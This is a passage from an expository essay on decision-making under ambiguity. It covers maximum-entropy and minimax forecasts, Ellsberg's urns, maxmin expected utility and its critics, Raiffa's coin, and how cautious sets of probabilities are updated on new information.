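| Worst case for guessing | infinite | 0.938 | 0.844 |
| Uniform | 1.792 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The cautious Brier forecast does worse under log loss than the uniform forecast if the die shows a one 30% of the time and a six otherwise. Someone who adopts either of the first two distributions will always guess six, and will always be wrong if the die only ever shows a four or five. A distribution that is safe under one loss can therefore be riskier under another than the uniform forecast, which ignores the average.

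A loss that no forecast can affect can still change the cautious forecast. Suppose a forecaster under log loss also loses 1 nat whenever a six comes up, whatever the forecast. This extra loss is no evidence about the die, but it makes sixes worse for the forecaster, so nature gives them more probability, and the cautious forecast of a six rises from 34.7% to 44.9%. Milnor's axioms exposed this weakness in minimax loss.

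Any distribution in Γ is the cautious forecast for some loss. Suppose an office has a forecaster who gives six a probability of one half and each other face one tenth, and it scores a newcomer by the newcomer's Brier loss minus the incumbent's. A newcomer who copies the incumbent scores zero on every toss. Any other forecast has a positive expected loss if the incumbent is right, so copying is the only cautious choice. Grünwald and Dawid note that measuring loss relative to a fixed act never changes which act is best under a known distribution, but it generally changes the entropy and the cautious act.

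Minimising the greatest regret would remove the effects of the payment and the incumbent, because both cancel out. We would still have to choose between the Brier score and log loss.

### The argument for log loss as a default

Jürgen Landes and Jon Williamson, in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013), defend a single answer. They point out that people usually have to decide how strongly to believe something before they know what will depend on it. They therefore ask what loss one should presume when the true one is unknown, and propose four conditions:

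1. Fully believing a true proposition costs nothing.
2. The loss rises strictly as belief in a true proposition falls.
3. The loss on a proposition depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition.
4. Losses on unrelated propositions add up.

If someone believes two unrelated truths to degrees x and y, their belief in both is xy. By the third and fourth conditions, the loss f must then satisfy f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only such losses that also meet the other two conditions are −k log x for some positive constant k. Zero-one loss violates the second condition, because a small drop in belief often leaves the guess unchanged. The Brier score violates the third, because it depends on how the forecaster spreads probability over the faces that did not come up.

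The argument relies heavily on the fourth condition, that losses on unrelated truths add up. The squared gap (1 − x)² meets the first three conditions, but a belief of one half in each of two unrelated truths then loses 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 separately and 0.5625 for the two together. It isn't obvious that losses should add up, even by default. For example, a traveller who needs two trains to run loses the day if either is cancelled, and loses no more if both are. Landes and Williamson also guard against the worst case when the chances are unknown, but adopt a plausible default when the loss function is unknown. Someone who knows that their loss is the Brier score has no reason, on this argument, to use log loss instead.

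The argument does achieve more than a choice of loss, because it derives from minimising the worst-case expected loss, rather than assumes, that degrees of belief should be probabilities and should fit the evidence. To do this, Landes and Williamson score beliefs about every proposition, such as "the number is even", and not just about single faces. The propositions then need weights, which can change the answer. In one of their examples, the probabilities of the three possible outcomes satisfy p₁ + 2.75p₂ + 7.1p₃ = 1.7. Shannon's entropy gives the second outcome a probability of 28.6%, while giving every proposition equal weight raises it to 33.3%. They suggest that requiring the answer not to depend on the language used to describe the possibilities can single out Shannon's version. *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages* (Landes and Williamson, 2015) extends the approach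 to languages that can describe objects and their properties.

### The argument from worst-case inaccuracy

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2016) treated the loss as a measure of how far beliefs are from the truth, regardless of their practical effects. *Justifying the principle of indifference* (Williamson 2018) sets out Pettigrew's argument, which concerns someone with no evidence. It assumes that relabelling the possibilities doesn't affect inaccuracy, and that any non-uniform beliefs are more inaccurate than uniform ones in at least one case. Uniform beliefs are then equally inaccurate in every case, so any others have a greater maximum inaccuracy. Someone who wants to minimise the maximum inaccuracy should therefore treat the possibilities as equally likely.

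The Brier score and log loss both satisfy these assumptions, so the argument holds for either. The disagreement over the die arises only because the evidence favours some faces over others, and the argument doesn't settle that case. All six faces remain possible when the average is 4.5, so someone who minimises the greatest Brier loss on any single face will announce the uniform forecast and ignore the average. If they first discard every forecast with a different average, they will give 9% to each of faces 1 to 4, 24% to face 5 and 40% to face 6. This fourth answer differs from the Brier forecast that minimises the greatest *expected* loss.

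Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the resulting indifference makes it impossible to learn from experience. Someone who gives every sequence of coin tosses the same probability never changes their forecast for the next toss, like the forecaster who guarded against a fair coin. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) examines the argument's reliance on maximin. Williamson notes that a weaker rule, which only forbids beliefs that are certain to be less accurate than some alternative, doesn't support indifference. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, revised his position and now holds that uniform priors are permissible but not required. On that view, caution no longer determines a single belief, even for someone without evidence.

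### A policy instead of a belief

One can also deny that any of these distributions is a belief. On this view, the evidence about the die supports the whole of Γ, in which the chance of a six ranges from zero to 70%, and the worst-case distribution is only a step in calculating a policy. The guessing game supports this reading, because the cautious player guesses six four times as often as three, while someone who really gave both faces a probability of one quarter would have no reason to prefer either. With log loss and the Brier score, it is easier to read the policy as a belief because the player's act is to announce probabilities.

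Williamson gives part of the argument for this view while defending cautious degrees of belief. He argues that, as far as the pursuit of truth is concerned, beliefs are rational whenever they are compatible with the evidence. Every distribution in Γ is compatible with it. If only the maximum entropy distribution were, someone whose beliefs matched the truth exactly could count as contradicting the evidence, which he calls perverse. The reason for choosing one member of Γ must therefore be practical.

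Williamson's example is a patient whose evidence puts the chance of surviving cancer between 56% and 86%. Confidence is known to improve survival, so the patient has a good reason to believe the higher figure, but the reason is practical rather than evidential. Williamson still regards degrees of belief chosen for practical reasons as beliefs, and as the ones a rational person should have. But if the reasons are practical, it is less surprising that different losses call for different degrees of belief.

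The policy view is inconvenient for anyone who must publish a forecast without knowing how others will use it. For the die, the forecaster could report the average of 4.5 and let each reader work out the cautious act for their own losses. With more complicated evidence, this may be too hard for readers, so a default such as log loss has practical appeal.

Grünwald and Dawid remain neutral. They say that someone who already accepts the robust Bayes rule might take their theorem as a justification for maximising entropy, but they warn that the rule has its own problems. One referee remarked that they had not resolved the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating but "spread it to a new level of abstraction and generality".

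## Bets on an urn of unknown contents: maxmin expected utility and its critics

The die problem left open whether a cautious person holds a single probability or only follows a policy. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, approached a similar question by looking at how people bet. His 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people make deliberate, orderly choices that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Economists later explained these choices by supposing that people hold a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and judge each bet by the distribution that gives it the lowest expected utility. Critics reply that this explanation treats a habit of suspicion as a requirement of rationality.

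### Ellsberg's urns

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the bettor isn't told the mixture in the second. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour, and nothing otherwise. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and the same is true for black.

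Suppose such a person gave probability r to drawing red from the second urn. The preference about red requires r to be below one half, but the preference about black requires 1 − r to be below one half, which means r must be above one half. A dislike of risk can't explain these preferences, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so only the chance of winning matters.

Ellsberg's better-known example has one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

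| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer betting on red to betting on black, which would make red more probable than black. They also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", which would make black more probable than red. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair lose and both in the second pair win, so yellow seems to give no reason to switch from red to black. Savage had made this reasoning one of his axioms, the sure-thing principle. He proved that anyone who obeys the axioms acts as if they maximised expected utility under one probability distribution, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. Yet Savage himself made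 the choices that violate the principle when Ellsberg asked him the questions.

These choices are attractive because, as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) point out in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, people have much better information about red, and about "black or yellow", than about the alternatives. Ellsberg thought that people who choose this way act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting it.

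The pattern is common but far from universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions experiments in which it was rarer than researchers usually suppose. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, writes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn if the urns contain ten possible colours instead of two.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed exactly which preferences rank acts by their lowest expected utility over a credal set (*Maxmin expected utility*, 1989). In their framework, an act gives the decision maker a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. When two acts are mixed equally, a fair coin decides in each state which act's prize the decision maker receives. An equal mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black therefore gives an even chance of $100 whichever colour comes up.

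The theorem rests on six axioms.

1. The decision maker can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. If one act gives at least as good a lottery as another in every state, it is at least as good overall.
3. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. The decision maker is not indifferent between all acts.
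5. *Certainty independence.* If f is at least as good as g, this remains true after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state.
6. *Uncertainty aversion.* If f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ordinary expected utility needs a stronger version of the fifth axiom, certainty independence, in which mixing both acts with *any* third act preserves the preference between them. Someone indifferent between bets on red and black from the second urn would then have to be indifferent between the bet on black and an equal mixture of the two. But the mixture has a known one-half chance of winning, while the chance of black is unknown. Mixing in a bet on black hedges a bet on red but not another bet on black. Certainty independence covers only mixtures with constant acts, which can't hedge anything, so it lets people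 value hedges. Uncertainty aversion requires that they never dislike them.

Preferences satisfy the six axioms exactly when there is a utility function u and a closed convex set C of distributions such that f is at least as good as g whenever

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] ≥ min over P in C of E_P[u(g)],

and only then. The choices determine C uniquely, and they determine u up to its zero point and unit. With utility as the negative of loss, this is the robust Bayes rule.

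The minimum comes from the last two axioms. Write V(f) for the utility of a sure outcome that the person considers as good as f. Certainty independence implies that shrinking all of f's utilities by a common factor, or adding a constant to them, does the same to V(f). Uncertainty aversion makes V concave, since a mixture of acts is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. A concave function that scales in this way is the lower edge of a family of linear functions, as the umbrella's entropy was the lower edge of two straight lines. Each linear function is a weighted sum of the utilities in each state. The second axiom ensures that no weight is negative, and the weights must add up to one because V gives a constant act its own utility. Each weighted sum is therefore an expected utility under some distribution, and V(f) is the lowest of these expected utilities.

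If the person never strictly prefers a hedge, C contains one distribution and the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. For Ellsberg's 90 balls, the rule compares the lower ends of the ranges in the table. It ranks red (1/3) above black (0), and "black or yellow" (2/3) above "red or yellow" (1/3).

### Evidence or attitude

In the earlier problems the credal set came from evidence, such as a weather forecast or the average of a die. Gilboa and Marinacci give a similar case in which John, a 70-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, looks up his chance of developing heart disease within ten years. Five medical websites give 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. John has no good reason to adopt one figure and ignore the others, so a set running from 25% to 53% describes what he has learned.

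In the theorem, however, the set comes from the person's choices. Suppose someone finds a bet on either colour from the second urn as good as a bet with a known 40% chance of winning. Their set then runs from 40% to 60% red, although nothing they know about the urn rules out 10% red.

Hill uses the difference to answer a common objection. If the set had to match the evidence, it would contain every possible mixture, and in the worst case a bet on the second urn would have no chance of winning. The person would then prefer an urn known to hold one winning ball in 100, which seems absurdly cautious. Hill replies that nobody expects a Bayesian's single probability to contain only objective information, so the set needn't either. This leaves open why someone acts on the range from 40% to 60%. They may believe that very lopsided urns are rare, or they may be willing to tolerate some uncertainty.

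A person's bets on the urn can't settle which mixtures they allow or which decision rule they follow. Suppose one person allows every mixture from all black to all red and follows Hurwicz's rule, giving the worst case a weight of 60% and the best case 40%. They value a bet that pays 1 on red at 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. A second person, who allows only mixtures between 40% and 60% red and looks only at the worst case, gives the bet the same value. So does a third, who follows a rule of Ellsberg's and averages a best estimate of 50% red with the worst possible case, giving the estimate a weight of 80%. All three also agree about every other act that depends on the ball's colour.

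Hill reports a theorem that, under maxmin expected utility, one of two people with the same utilities is more averse to uncertainty exactly when their set of priors contains the other's. A difference in attitude to uncertainty therefore looks like a difference in belief. Hill thinks this matters for public decisions, such as those on climate policy, in which experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. If experts report a set that reflects their own tolerance for uncertainty, they make part of the decision for society.

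The distinction also affects what the rule guarantees. If the evidence supports the whole set and nothing outside it, the worst case limits the expected loss. But if the decision maker narrowed the set to between 40% and 60% out of boldness, and the urn holds ten red balls, a bet on red supposedly worth at least 0.4 has only a one in ten chance of winning.

### A different bet, a different belief

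Even with a fixed set, the implied belief depends on the bet. Suppose the share of red balls may be anything from 40% to 60%. If only red pays, nature chooses the lowest share, so the decision maker acts as if 40% of the balls were red. The same person acts as if 60% were red when only black pays. Someone who holds both bets is certain to receive $100, so nature is indifferent among the shares in the set.

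The difference can be large, as John's case shows. Suppose heart disease would cost him $10,000 and he cares only about expected money. Without insurance, his worst case is a 53% chance of the loss, so he would pay up to $5,300 for full cover. A stranger who has read the same five websites and has nothing at stake would pay at most $2,500 for a ticket worth $10,000 if John falls ill, because the buyer's worst case is a 25% chance of John's illness. The stranger also wouldn't issue such a ticket for less than $5,300. The same evidence thus supports actions based on 53% and actions based on 25%, though neither number is anyone's estimate of John's risk.

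### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with a simple plan. Toss a fair coin, then bet on red from the second urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If the share of red balls is r, the chance of winning is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½.

The unknown urn is therefore as good as the known one for anybody who can flip a coin to choose a color. As in the earlier game of guessing heads or tails, the random choice is an equalizer that guarantees a one-half chance of winning, and nature's strategy at the saddle point is an even mixture of red and black balls. A cautious person with a coin acts on the same 50% that a Bayesian would probably choose by symmetry.

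Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested a sharper version. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, or on green or yellow from an urn whose mixture they didn't know. A bet on white wins 49% of the time, while Raiffa's plan of tossing a fair coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time whatever the second urn's mixture. Anyone who can carry out the plan therefore has no reason to bet on white. More generally, Wald's complete class theorem implies that if people can randomise and then keep to the result, any choice consistent with a standard model of ambiguity aversion is also consistent with expected utility.

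It is hard to keep to the coin's result. Once the coin has landed heads, the person faces a bet on one colour from the unknown urn, and if their set of probabilities still runs from 40% to 60%, that bet is worth only 40%. They would rather toss again, or go back to white. The problem is how sets should change with new information, even information as irrelevant as a coin toss. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a continuing debate about whether a coin tossed in one's head removes ambiguity. It cites a proposal by Sophie Bade that people should not revise their beliefs in response to a signal unrelated to the urn. If the person still holds the belief that supported the plan, an even mixture, after the toss, they still value the bet at 50% and have no reason to toss again.

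Other theorists describe people for whom the coin never helps. One case in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) is a person who is neutral towards randomising beforehand and values a lottery over bets at the average of the bets' separate worst-case values, so a coin toss between two bets worth 40% each is also worth 40%. Not randomising can leave a person worse off. In the employment problem of *Ambiguous Contracts*, an employer can profit from a worker's aversion to ambiguity by leaving the terms of pay ambiguous, but only if the worker cannot randomise.

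Kuzmics and colleagues let each participant make a single choice. Some could choose only white, green or yellow. Others could also choose Raiffa's plan as a single bet, in which a third party would toss a fair coin after the balls were drawn and the experimenter would place the bet on green or yellow accordingly. Some participants first watched two short videos. One explained that the plan wins half the time whichever ball is drawn. The other explained that once the coin has landed, nobody can state the chance of winning.

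| Share betting on white | No coin bet on offer | Coin bet on offer |
|---|---|---|
| No videos | 45% | 37% |
| Both videos | 58% | 23% |

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people remain averse to ambiguity after reflection, because the videos reduced bets on white only when the coin bet was on offer. But each group had fewer than 61 people, so the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance. Almost a quarter of those who saw both videos also bet on white when the list included a strictly better bet, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows. So some of the choices economists attribute to ambiguity aversion are probably mistakes.

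Raiffa's coin-flip plan is often unavailable outside the laboratory. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine Mary, who is considering an investment in a beach resort that will fail if the climate changes too much. They stress that her problem lacks the symmetry of an urn, so she can't just call the chance 50%. The plan works without symmetrical beliefs, but it needs a second bet that pays the same prize whenever the first one loses. Nobody is offering Mary an equally profitable business that succeeds only if the resort fails.

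### The Game of Drawers

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maxmin expected utility doesn't even provide the caution that makes it attractive. In his Game of Drawers, a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Average of A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 | $3 | $2 for certain |
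| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 | $5 | $10 for certain |

The player knows the odds inside the drawers but has no probability for the boxes. If dollars measure utility, drawer A has an expected value of at least $3 and drawer B at least $2, so a maxmin player takes drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares expects most people to take drawer B. In his view, a maxmin player guards against the worst case only where the probabilities are unknown, and accepts risks with known odds as readily as any Bayesian.

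The player often loses $1,000 because the example assumes that each dollar is worth as much as the last, not because of maxmin. Someone who knew they had Box 1 and maximised expected dollars would take the same drawer. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a player would need about $50 million before drawer A in Box 1 became better than a certain $2. With less money, the maxmin player takes drawer B too. Soares himself says that caution about money belongs in the conversion from dollars to utility, and both rules can include it there.

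The objection is stronger if the numbers in the table are already utilities. Drawer A is then better by 1 in Box 1 and worse by 5 in Box 2. If q is the probability of Box 1, the expected utilities are

drawer A: 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q

drawer B: 2q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 8q.

An expected-utility maximiser takes drawer A only if q, the probability of Box 1, is above 5/6, and nothing in the game suggests that Box 1 is that likely. A maxmin player would still take drawer A even if drawer B paid a million in Box 2. Randomising makes no difference, because both drawers are worse in Box 1, so nature is certain to choose that box.

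Savage's ladder had the same defect, and minimising the greatest regret fixes it here too. Taking drawer B in Box 1 has a regret of 1 and taking drawer A in Box 2 has a regret of 5, so someone who follows this rule takes drawer B with probability 5/6, or always if they can't randomise. The Game of Drawers is therefore a good argument against judging acts by their lowest expected utility when one state is worse whatever one does, but a weaker argument against using sets of probabilities.

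The result also depends heavily on which uncertainties count as ambiguous, since it requires a player who is completely ignorant about the boxes and almost perfectly informed about the drawers. If the player's evidence caps the probability of Box 1 at 80%, drawer A is worth at least 3.4 and drawer B at least 3.6, so maxmin takes drawer B. It also takes drawer B if the boxes are still wholly ambiguous but the chance of winning inside drawer A might be 0.998% instead of exactly 1%, because drawer A in Box 1 could then be worth less than 1.

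Soares calls such a division of uncertainty arbitrary. It isn't arbitrary for Ellsberg's urns, because somebody has counted the balls in one urn and not in the other. But the division is this clear in few decisions, and when a slight doubt about a 1% chance can reverse a choice, a defender of the rule has to explain how to make the division.

### A Bayesian who expects the worst

Soares also argues that maxmin needs no new theory of rationality, because a Bayesian with a strange enough prior would behave the same way. His example, Paranoid Perry, maximises expected utility but is certain that nature will settle every ambiguity against Perry. Soares considers this belief absurd because no amount of good luck could change it, and concludes that a rule leading to the same choices is no better. An ordinary Bayesian also plays defensively when there are signs of an opponent, but doesn't have to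 otherwise.

To imitate the usual choices in Ellsberg's two-urn problem, Perry must expect few red balls when betting on red and few black balls when betting on black. No fixed mixture fits both expectations, so Perry has to believe that the urn's contents depend on the bet, which is stranger than being pessimistic about a fixed urn. A person who follows maxmin doesn't have to believe this, because maxmin's guarantee holds whether or not nature is hostile. Perry and that person can therefore make the same choices, but the match doesn't establish their reasons.

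Sometimes, though, Perry's belief is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit formed where others can manipulate the odds. A stranger who offers a bet on black balls may well have left them out of the urn. On this account, the habit works in ordinary life but fails in the laboratory. A Bayesian who took the stranger's motives into account could make the same choices with a single probability distribution rather than a set of them.

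Some refusals have a still simpler explanation. Soares would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a bet that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and would refuse the same bet on tails, but would happily take both together and make a certain dollar. Advocates of maxmin cite this pattern as a sign of ambiguity aversion. Soares says it arises because losing a million dollars hurts more than winning a million helps. He is right about the coin, but his explanation doesn't extend to Ellsberg's urns, where the only possible outcomes are $100 and nothing.

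In Soares's next example, two people have played a tennis match. One was much better than the other, but you don't know which. A trusted friend gives you a long logical formula that is true if Anabel won and false if she lost. You haven't yet worked out whether it is true, but you know that once you do, your probability that Anabel won will be either 0 or 1. If your credal set contains both values, maxmin rules out a $1 bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one, because in the worst case the player you backed has certainly lost.

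Either of two small changes reverses the refusal. If every probability in the set gives each player at least a one in a hundred million chance of winning, a $1 bet on either player has an expected gain of at least $9. If you toss Raiffa's coin to choose the player, you have a half chance of winning the bet whoever wins the match, for an expected gain of about $500 million. The person therefore refuses only if the set includes both certainty that one player will win and certainty that the other will, and if they don't consider tossing a coin.

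The set probably shouldn't include those certainties. A tossed coin under a cup has also landed already, and anyone who looked would give heads a probability of 0 or 1. If that were enough to make the coin ambiguous, every unknown fact would be ambiguous, and maxmin would reduce to comparing the worst possible outcomes. A set based on present evidence would leave out probabilities that only further work could justify. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow a set with both certainties, so this defence needs a theory of evidence that the axioms don't contain.

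### Turning a reason for caution into a prior

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, argues more generally in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that anyone who judges options by a minimum should have a reason to expect this to work well. Once they can state that reason, they can use it to improve the weights in an ordinary average, which can also balance caution against other benefits.

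Armstrong considers an AI system that is uncertain which of many quantities people care about. Suppose it would be disastrous for certain quantities to fall below zero, but the system has only a long list of candidates, most of which could fall below zero without harm. A system that maximises the minimum must protect every candidate, whatever else it has to sacrifice. If one is already negative, the system will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of raising it. A system that maximises a weighted average can take into account that most candidates don't matter.

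The argument works well for the Game of Drawers. A player might suspect that the organiser saves money by giving most players Box 1. The player can then estimate how often this happens, and take drawer A if the estimate is more than five times in six and drawer B if it is less. A maxmin player would take drawer A in both cases, so the player who estimates the probability makes better use of the suspicion.

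Wald's complete class theorem implies that a cautious act is usually a best reply to some prior, but that prior is calculated from the bet and changes with it. The prior was 40% red when only red paid and 50% when a coin could choose the colour. The theorem therefore doesn't prove Armstrong's point, which requires a prior that expresses the reason for caution before anyone knows what bets are on offer. Armstrong describes his own argument as not fully proven.

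He also considers that the reason may be a theorem limiting how badly a minimum can turn out, and answers that such a theorem could help in designing a better average. The factory inspector's estimate shows how this might work. It is formally a Bayesian average, but its prior was chosen to give a guarantee and doesn't represent an opinion about defective parts.

A reader's comment on Armstrong's essay describes a case with a real opponent. Someone must drive across ground where an enemy has laid a limited number of mines, and cannot predict where they are. The commenter suggests working out the most damaging way to place the mines, since the enemy will have done the same, and then choosing a route at random with suitable probabilities. With two equally good roads and one mine, the driver should take each road with probability one half. A driver who only believed that each road was equally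 likely to be mined would have no reason to randomise, and might take the same road every day until the enemy noticed. A Bayesian can avoid this by modelling the enemy as able to learn, but must then predict what the enemy will expect the driver to do, which means solving the game.

Armstrong's conversion is most convincing when the reason for caution is something whose frequency can be roughly estimated, such as how often organisers cheat. The conversion is harder when the evidence supports no particular weights. John could average the figures from his five websites and get 36%, but that average would depend on how many sites happened to copy the same formula. Infra-Bayesians start from the possibility that the truth is not among the hypotheses to which the prior gives weight, which is even harder to put into a prior.

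## A clue of unknown relevance: how cautious beliefs are updated

A cautious person who tosses Raiffa's coin to choose a colour may want to toss it again once it has landed. Other observations can cause the same trouble. Suppose one third of a doctor's patients with certain symptoms have tuberculosis and the rest have flu. The doctor is about to learn whether one of these patients lives north or south of a river. Address may be related to disease, but the doctor has no idea how strongly or in which direction. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses a doctor in this position to argue that people are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

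### How a free clue does harm

The doctor must state a probability q that the patient has tuberculosis, and the loss is the squared error, which is (1 − q)² if the patient has it and q² if not. The credal set contains every joint distribution of address and disease in which the overall chance of tuberculosis is 1/3.

A doctor who plans ahead chooses one forecast for northern patients and one for southern patients. Saying 1/3 for both gives an expected loss of 1/3 × 4/9 + 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/9, however address and disease are related. No other plan has as good a guarantee. If address and disease are unrelated and the two addresses are equally common, forecasts of q for the north and r for the south have an expected loss of

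2/9 + ½(q − 1/3)² + ½(r − 1/3)²,

which is above 2/9 unless both forecasts are 1/3. The cautious plan is therefore to ignore the address.

Now suppose the doctor makes no plan, learns that the patient lives in the north, and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. The chance of tuberculosis becomes 1 under a distribution in which only tuberculosis patients live in the north, and 0 under one in which only flu patients live there. Every value in between is also possible, and the same happens if the patient lives in the south. The range of probabilities therefore widens whatever the doctor learns, which statisticians call dilation. With a range from 0 to 1, the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is 1/2, and its loss is 1/4.

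The clue raises the doctor's actual average loss as well as weakening the guarantee. A doctor who says 1/2 loses exactly 1/4 on every patient, while one who always says 1/3 loses 2/9 on average, so the clue raises the average loss by an eighth. If only 1% of patients had tuberculosis, it would raise the average loss from 0.0099 to 0.25. Grünwald and Halpern credit the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with the observation that someone who updates this way would pay not to receive the information. This doctor would pay up to 1/36, the difference between 1/4 and 2/9, to avoid learning the address.

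Dilation can reasonably describe what someone knows. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, cite Peter Walley's example of two fair coin tosses, where the second may depend on the first in any way. Someone who has seen the first toss doesn't know the chance of heads on the second. Dilation becomes a problem when they act on the worst case in the widened range.

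### Two opponents

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of forecast by describing two games against a bookie, who plays nature's part.

| | Early bookie | Late bookie |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clue | Chooses a distribution from the set | Does nothing |
| After both players see the clue | Does nothing | Chooses a distribution from the set |
| Then | The doctor announces a forecast | The doctor announces a forecast |
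| Cautious forecast | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The doctor's best plan against the early bookie minimises the worst-case expected loss calculated before the clue arrives. Against the late bookie, the best act minimises the worst-case expected loss after the doctor has updated every distribution on the clue. The doctor has no reason to change their mind partway through either game, and seems inconsistent only if they plan for one bookie and then play against the other. Free information can harm the doctor in the late game because the bookie also receives it and may make better use of it.

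This diagnosis also helps in choosing between the forecasts. Nobody decides which disease a patient has after seeing the patient's address, so the doctor should plan for the early bookie. A customs officer should plan for the late bookie if smugglers learn each morning which lane is open before deciding what to load, because last year's overall smuggling rate may not hold in that lane.

The updated set is also a poor description of the doctor's patients. It allows every chance of tuberculosis from 0 to 1 for both northerners and southerners, yet exactly a third of all these patients have the disease. Grünwald and Halpern call an update rule calibrated if the set it produces matches the possible chances among all the cases in which it produces that set. Ignoring the address is calibrated here, but updating every distribution is not.

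### When to ignore a clue and when to use it

Ignoring the clue is an optimal plan if, for each overall chance of disease that the set allows, the set also contains a distribution with that chance in which the clue and the disease are unrelated. The doctor's set meets this condition. Grünwald and Halpern show that the result holds for any loss that depends only on the forecast and the disease.

Ignoring the clue can be a mistake if the stakes depend on it. In one example, a person guesses whether an event will happen, and a wrong guess loses 1 if the clue and the event match and 2 if they differ. If the event has a chance of one half, someone who always makes the same guess could lose 1 on average. Someone who guesses at random, agreeing with the clue with probability 1/3, loses 2/3 on average, however the clue and the event are related.

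The condition also fails if the doctor knows something about the connection. Suppose half the patients live in the north, and a survey puts the chance of tuberculosis there between 40% and 60%. Since the overall rate is one third, the chance in the south must be between 6.7% and 26.7%.

| Method | Forecast in the north | Forecast in the south | Greatest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan ahead | 40% | 26.7% | 0.2178 |
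| Ignore the address | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.2222 |
| Update every distribution | 50% | 26.7% | 0.2228 |

Updating every distribution does slightly worse than ignoring the survey and the address. It moves the northern forecast to 50% because a northern patient is hardest to predict at that rate. But it does not account for the fact that a 50% rate in the north would make southern patients much easier to predict. The best plan uses the clue by applying Bayes' rule to a single distribution, the one nature chooses before anyone sees an address. Grünwald and Halpern point out that the cautious plan always has this form when the set is convex, although the distribution depends on the loss.

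Their version of the Monty Hall problem shows a larger gap. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when both remaining doors hide goats, so after the host's move the chance that the first choice was right could be anything from 0 to 1/2. A contestant who plans ahead should always switch, which wins two times in three however the host chooses. If switching carries a tiny penalty, a contestant who updates every distribution switches slightly less than half the time and wins only about half the time. With that penalty, a contestant who ignores the open door keeps the first choice and wins one time in three.

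### Rectangular sets

Planning ahead agrees with updating every distribution if the set of distributions is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution made by combining the frequencies of the two addresses from one member with a chance of disease at each address taken from any member. These chances can come from different members for the two addresses.

For example, suppose half the patients live in the north, and separate surveys put the chance of tuberculosis between 20% and 40% in the north and between 10% and 30% in the south. If any rate in one range can be combined with any rate in the other, the set is rectangular. The doctor plans to say 40% in the north and 30% in the south, and still prefers those answers after learning the address. The original set isn't rectangular, because the overall rate of exactly one third links the two addresses. If everyone in the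 north has tuberculosis, for instance, at most a third of the patients can live there.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) derived rectangularity from axioms for choices over time. Their central axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires that people still want to follow their plan for an observation after they make it. Together with the other axioms for maxmin expected utility over time, it implies that the set of distributions is rectangular and that every distribution is updated by Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Halpern prove a related result for a single observation. If the set is rectangular, any act that is cautious after updating also belongs to a cautious plan. The converse also holds if every distribution gives every observation a positive probability.

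We can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but for the original doctor this means adding every joint distribution of address and disease. The planned forecast then becomes 1/2 and matches the updated one, but only because the doctor has discarded the one thing they knew. Rectangularity is therefore a reasonable assumption when the evidence about each branch comes separately, but imposing it is not a way to fix the inconsistency when the evidence is about all the branches together.

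### Maximum entropy and conditioning

Maximising Shannon entropy also leads the doctor to ignore the address. Among all joint distributions with an overall disease rate of 1/3, address and disease are independent in the one with the greatest entropy, so the forecast stays at 1/3. With other kinds of evidence, though, maximising entropy can give results that conflict with any form of Bayesian updating, and this conflict carries over to Grünwald and Dawid's general theory.

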